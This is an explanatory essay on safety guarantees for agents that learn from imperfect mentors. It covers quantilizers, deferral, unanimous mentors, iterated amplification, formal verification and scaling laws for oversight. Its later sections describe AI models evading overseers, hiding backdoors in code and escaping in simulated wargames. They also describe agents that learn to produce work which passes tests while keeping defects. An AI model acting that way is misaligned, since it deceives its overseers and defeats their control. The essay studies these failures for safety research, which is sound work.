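Suppose that playing B ten times in a row destroys a machine. If the four-action mentor acts alone for a million steps, it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this. Now suppose the mentor is paired with a Golden Handcuffs agent whose L makes every longer run of Bs a new event, but allows the agent to repeat a run after a single precedent.

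The agent repeatedly plays the longest run of Bs that has a precedent, followed by one A. Sometimes a random hand-over to the mentor begins just after the run of Bs. The mentor plays B 10% of the time, and when it does so here, it sets a precedent for a run that is one B longer. If hand-overs are equally likely at any point in the agent's cycle, it takes fewer than 500 of them on average to get from single Bs to the fatal run of ten. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule given earlier, this takes roughly 100,000 steps. The safety theorem holds throughout, because the mentor plays the fatal B.

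Plaut and colleagues' agent is less exposed to this fault because it rarely enters states that its mentor avoids, but this also keeps it from outperforming the mentor. When an agent improves by entering new states, its mentor's experience becomes less relevant.

The table brings the schemes together. "Allowed" means that the fault alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

| Scheme | Mediocre choices | Random slips | Inconsistent answers | Blind spot | Situations the agent created |
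|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | Allowed, but no improvement | At most the mentor's rate | Allowed if a listed model fits | The mentor's risk | Rare, because the agent acts like the mentor |
| Quantilizer | Allowed, with limited gains | Up to 1/q times the mentor's rate | Allowed | Up to 1/q times the mentor's risk | Limit is relative to what the mentor would do there |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Allowed | One slip sets a precedent | Allowed if a listed model fits | Danger gains a precedent | Mentor's actions not covered |
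| Ebtekar and Cohen's agent | Allowed | Enough slips set a precedent | Allowed | Danger gains precedents | Unresolved |
| Kosoy's agent | Allowed, and can reach the optimum | Fails | Allowed if probabilities are fixed in each state | Fails | Fails unless the mentor is sane there |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Allowed, but no improvement | Fails, because answers are not fixed | Fails | The mentor's risk | Rare, because the agent acts like the mentor |
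| Learning from records (SPIBB) | Allowed | May copy the slip | Allowed | May multiply a rare danger | Few or no records to learn from |
| Overseer with a veto | Allowed | Missed dangers get through | A repeated attempt may get through | Agent may exploit it | Overseer may notice too late |

### Counting how often the mentor does something

A designer can make the delegating agent more tolerant of slips by having it check whether every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor at least a 1% chance of taking an action, rather than whether the mentor *ever* takes it. The best action still passes if ε is at least 1%, because an ε-sane mentor takes it with probability greater than ε.

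In the button example, the mentor's one-in-10,000 chance of pressing D is now too low for D to pass. The agent delegates until the mentor presses B, then presses B alone. The only danger is that the mentor presses D first, which has a 0.1% probability. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor alone would have a 63% chance of entering the trap, so the agent is now much safer than its mentor as well as earning more. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this change, but its argument about information might extend to it, since a probability above ε is almost as easy to tell from one in 10,000 as from zero.

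Requiring a minimum frequency of precedents works for longer than requiring a fixed number, because the mentor's slips accumulate as long as it keeps acting, while their frequency stays the same. The designer needs to know that slips are rarer than good choices. If the mentor stumbles on C as rarely as it slips into D, a minimum that excludes D also excludes C. The check also doesn't protect against a blind spot, because the mentor may repeat a dangerous action as often as a good one.

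### Asking several mentors

Several mentors can act as a check on each other if the agent needs their agreement before it acts. This is the opposite of the Golden Handcuffs rule, under which one mentor's example can be enough.

Suppose each mentor wrongly approves 1% of dangerous proposals, and the agent makes 1,000 of them. The table compares mentors whose errors are independent with mentors who share a blind spot. The blind spot covers one dangerous proposal in 1,000, so it accounts for a tenth of each mentor's errors. The rest of their errors are independent.

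| Mentors who must all approve | Chance that a dangerous proposal gets through, independent errors | Same chance, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 63% |

Each extra mentor makes a false approval 100 times less likely if the mentors' errors are independent. With the shared blind spot, the third mentor lowers that risk by almost nothing, and the fifth by even less. Mentors with the same training, information or habits could easily share a tenth of their errors, so a designer gains more from finding a different kind of mentor than from adding another similar one.

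*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a related limit for agents that learn from several imperfect sources of feedback. With M sources, K episodes and a total imperfection of ω, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of the order

min{K, max(√(K/M), ω)}

up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 episodes, going from one source to 100 reduces √(K/M) from 100 to 10. But if ω is 50, the lower bound can't fall below 50 however many sources there are. If ω grows in proportion to K, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero.

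Requiring all the mentors to agree also blocks some good actions. If each mentor independently rejects 5% of harmless proposals, three mentors will all approve a harmless proposal 86% of the time, and ten will all approve it only 60% of the time. A majority vote among three would approve over 99% of harmless proposals, but it would also approve 0.03% of dangerous ones, compared with 0.0001% under unanimity. Under a unanimous rule, one mentor that can't tell C from D is enough to block C.

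### Learning when to trust the mentor

An agent can also learn where its mentor is unreliable. In research on *learning to defer*, a program learns whether to decide a case itself or pass it to an expert who may be wrong. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the program to adapt to its expert, for example by concentrating on cases where the expert is less accurate.

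Suppose 80% of cases are routine. The agent is right in 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and the mentor is right in 90% of both. Alone, the agent is right 88% of the time and the mentor 90%. If the agent decides the routine cases and leaves the rest to the mentor, together they are right 94% of the time.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applied this idea to doctors' prescriptions. For each case it left to the doctor, the algorithm received the reward of the doctor's choice plus an adjustable bonus. This encouraged it to defer when the doctor was right and to decide when the doctor was likely to be wrong. As it deferred more often, the gap between its results and the doctors' widened on the cases it still decided. But the researchers knew the outcome of every possible treatment, including those the doctors hadn't chosen,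 while an agent facing C and D has no record of what every option would lead to.

The agent also needs examples of the mentor's errors. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes how to select cases to find a human expert's errors with as few examples as possible. This is practical when errors are common and harmless, but catastrophes are rare and harmful. Plaut and colleagues also note that an agent sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how probable it was.

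When an agent makes a series of decisions, the timing of a hand-over also matters. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) compares deferring now with waiting one more step. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovery if the doctor takes over now, but only 60% if the program acts once more first. The program should defer immediately, even if it expects to defer at the next step anyway. This could help with the tenth B, because the agent would hand over while the mentor could still cope. But the agent would need to estimate how well the mentor would do from each state, including states the mentor has never seen.

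Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, also extend learning to defer from single decisions to sequences of them. Ebtekar and Cohen describe both methods as comparing the learned success rates of the program and the expert. Those rates can go out of date, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. Mozannar and Sontag point out that if the expert has information the program lacks, the program will have difficulty identifying which cases to pass to the expert.

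In a truly new situation, neither the agent nor the mentor has a success rate to compare. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent defers to the mentor because the situation is new, whether or not the mentor has done well in similar situations.

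## Can the improved agent serve as the next mentor?

Most guarantees in the earlier sections compare an agent with its mentor, so a designer might try to raise the standard by using a better mentor. An agent that outperforms its mentor could mentor a new agent, which could then mentor another.

Making the improved agent the next mentor can raise the performance guaranteed for its successor. With the four-action mentor, the theorems about pessimistic agents guarantee only 0.53 per step in the long run, though such an agent may well learn to play B every time and earn 0.8. If it does, and then mentors a successor of the same kind, the successor is guaranteed at least 0.8. But the successor only has to be as safe as its own mentor, so any danger that the first agent added becomes acceptable in the second.

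### Losses that add and factors that multiply

If each agent may earn up to 0.01 less per step than its mentor, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.53 to 0.43 after ten generations. Error probabilities add up in the same way, as in Thomas's corrected limit of kδ for k rounds.

Quantilizers are worse because their cost bounds multiply across rounds. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base policy, so three rounds at q = 0.1 allow up to 1,000 times the original mentor's expected cost. If every round uses the same score, the first keeps the best tenth of the mentor's behaviour, and each later round keeps the best tenth of what remains. Three rounds then have no advantage over a single round at q = 0.001, since both select the best thousandth of the mentor's behaviour.

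Take the mentor that plays D by mistake once in 1,000 steps, with a score that wrongly ranks D first:

| Policy | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mentor | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| First agent | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Second agent | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Third agent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All the useful improvement comes in the first round. The other two only replace B with D.

KL budgets can compound even faster. Suppose the mentor plays D once in a million steps, and each agent may diverge from its own mentor by 0.082 nats per step. The first agent can play D 1% of the time, the second about 7% and the third about 20%. The second agent's divergence from the original mentor is 0.74 nats per step, more than four times the two budgets combined. The budgets alone set no upper limit on this divergence, because it grows if the original mentor plays D even more rarely. The designer can prevent this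 compounding by using the original mentor as the base policy for every generation, but then no generation can diverge further from that mentor than the first could.

Kosoy's guarantee may not carry over at all when a trained agent becomes the next mentor. Her theorem requires a mentor that never enters a trap, but a trained agent has a small chance of having discarded the true hypothesis, so it may not meet this requirement.

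The rule against unprecedented events holds up better when an agent is promoted to mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof applies to any history, whoever produced it. A promoted agent's reward-maximizing part will therefore not be the first to cause a simple enough event, even in a situation that its successor has created. If the original mentor remains available for hand-overs, successive agents can all avoid such events as reliably as the first. For the same reason, none of them will ever play C.

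### What has to enter at each round

With the same rewards and evidence, a line of agents that starts with the four-action mentor can improve only until it always plays B. To improve further, a generation needs something the previous one lacked.

One possibility is new information about reward or danger. In the quantilizer example, suppose somebody discovers after the first round that the score ranks D too high and moves D to the bottom. The second round then selects only B, so the new agent is safer than the original mentor. But the discovery has to come before the first agent acts, because that agent would enter the trap after about 100 steps on average.

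More deliberation can also help if the mentor has the necessary information but no time to use it. Suppose a 1,000-page manual shows which untried action is D, but the mentor can read only ten pages before each decision. A hundred assistants could read ten pages each and report what they find. An independent check is a third possibility, provided the checker's mistakes differ from the agent's.

### A mentor who consults copies of the agent

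Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to add deliberation at each round, which they call *iterated amplification*. They intended it for tasks that are too large for a person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The mentor takes a question, puts smaller questions to copies of the agent and combines their answers.
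2. A second program learns to imitate the way the mentor divides questions and combines answers.
3. This program takes the mentor's place and, with copies of the agent, answers many more questions.
4. The agent learns to give those answers directly.

At first the agent answers at random, so the mentor has to work alone. Once the agent has learned some simple answers, the mentor can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the agent then learns those answers too. For example, to find where an item ends up after 64 rounds of the same shuffle, the mentor can have one copy of the agent trace it through the first 32 rounds and another trace it through the next 32. If each stage doubles the number of rounds the agent can handle, it needs only six stages to get from one round to 64.

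Repeated shuffling was one of five toy tasks in the experiments. Amplification solved all five and was at worst a little slower than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program served as the mentor, so the experiments didn't test whether people can divide real problems this way.

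The method uses no external reward. The agent learns the goal only from how the mentor divides questions and combines answers. In an exchange that MIRI published, Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. Amplification might find D in the 1,000-page manual, but thinking longer won't help if no record distinguishes C from D.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that safety would survive amplification. He imagines a bureaucracy in which each worker handles a small piece of a problem and nobody understands the whole. Even well-meaning workers could then carry out a harmful plan without knowing it. He also contrasts amplification with AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by learning to reproduce the results of its own searches. The rules of Go determine who has won, which gave AlphaGo an outside standard for correction that amplification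 lacks. Christiano replies that the aim is to start with agents that do no dangerous optimization and combine them without introducing any. He also wants a smarter agent to inspect each weaker agent's reasoning, which he concedes is itself a hard problem.

Small errors can also grow from round to round. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers and each is wrong 1% of the time, at least one of them is wrong 9.6% of the time. If the next round combines ten answers with that error rate, the figure rises to 63%. If the copies' errors were independent, taking a majority vote among three copies for each smaller answer would cut the 9.6% to 0.3%, so errors would shrink from round to round.

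Copies of the same agent are unlikely to make independent errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that related methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence, and that an overall safety assessment can be wrong even when every result behind it is correct. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person inspects the model whenever the training target changes. But the same model helps the person inspect it, and it may have the fault that the inspection is meant to find.

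### A mentor with a proof of safety

Formal verification could avoid some of this compounding by holding every generation to the same fixed standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the agent's actions, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

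The checker doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. People who trust that code can accept a proof they could never have found or even understood.

A verified mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen suggest, could take an untried action after proving it harmless, and so set the precedents their agent needs for C. But the world model used in the proof would already have to distinguish C from D, so somebody must first get that information from measurements or from knowledge of how the system works. The proof must also cover every situation in which the agent might hand over control, including those the mentor would never have entered on its own.

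A proof is only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for a million steps in the real world. The old value of ε may also be too low for a new generation, because more capable agents create situations nobody has observed. Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume this will happen.

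The specification can fail too, because harm is hard to define formally and a strong optimizer can go wrong when given a simpler proxy, as happened with average speed in the traffic simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that a world model at least makes the designer's assumptions explicit. Their examples range from translating computer code, where solutions already exist for simple cases, to household robots that must never injure anyone. Verified mentors seem much closer for code translation than for household robots.

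*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that certifying each stage of a self-modifying system as safe never certifies that the system will stay safe. Adding another AI as supervisor would raise the same question about the supervisor. This worst-case argument applies to a general test that would have to work for a whole class of systems. It does not rule out proofs about particular agents designed to be verifiable, but each successor would need its own proof.

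### How well can a weaker overseer check a stronger agent?

Without a proof, each generation has to judge the next by inspecting it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models can do this in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading its oversight. The researchers matched many pairs of models and gave each model a separate rating in each role, using the Elo scale from chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

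1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. To compare the models' general ability, the researchers used public ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
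|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in the group | Guards improve faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improve faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

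The success rate for Debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In all four games, success becomes less likely as the gap widens. This is consistent with earlier work by Kenton and colleagues (2024), which, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), found that weak models can judge stronger ones in some settings but not when the gap is too large.

These estimates already account for a chain of overseers. The first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the Guard for the next model, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are more likely to succeed, but a chain needs more of them. The next table shows the formula's results for a gap of 800 points, assuming that general ability helps both roles equally.

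| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage when abilities are equal | Neither side has an advantage when abilities are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.33% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Dividing oversight into steps can therefore help, unlike dividing quantilization into rounds, but only if the game favours the overseer. Even then, the best chain in this example fails two times out of three.

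Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results of a chain from fitted curves, assuming that the steps are independent. They may not be, because a model whose fault escapes one inspection may also be worse at inspecting the next model. The Houdinis were also only following instructions to deceive, and the flaws they hid in code were often obvious to people. A Guard wins by catching one attempt in one game, which does not prove that the other model is safe enough to become the next mentor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists long-term comparisons of review and control across successive systems as a research gap.

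Even when oversight is reliable, the chance of keeping control falls each time designers repeat it. If they run one chain of oversight a year, each chain has a 10% chance of failure and every failure is permanent, then by the formula of Engels and colleagues the chance of still having control falls to half in about 6.6 years. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for overseeing agents that act over many steps. It uses conformal methods, which adjust a threshold on known cases to keep errors near a chosen rate, but errors at a fixed rate still accumulate over the generations.

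The first overseer in a chain is usually a person, and people can misjudge how well they oversee agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their ability to detect defects varied substantially. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced software developers, who may trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If the next agent learns from approval given this way, it may learn to produce work that passes the same tests with the same defects, and later approve such work as a mentor.
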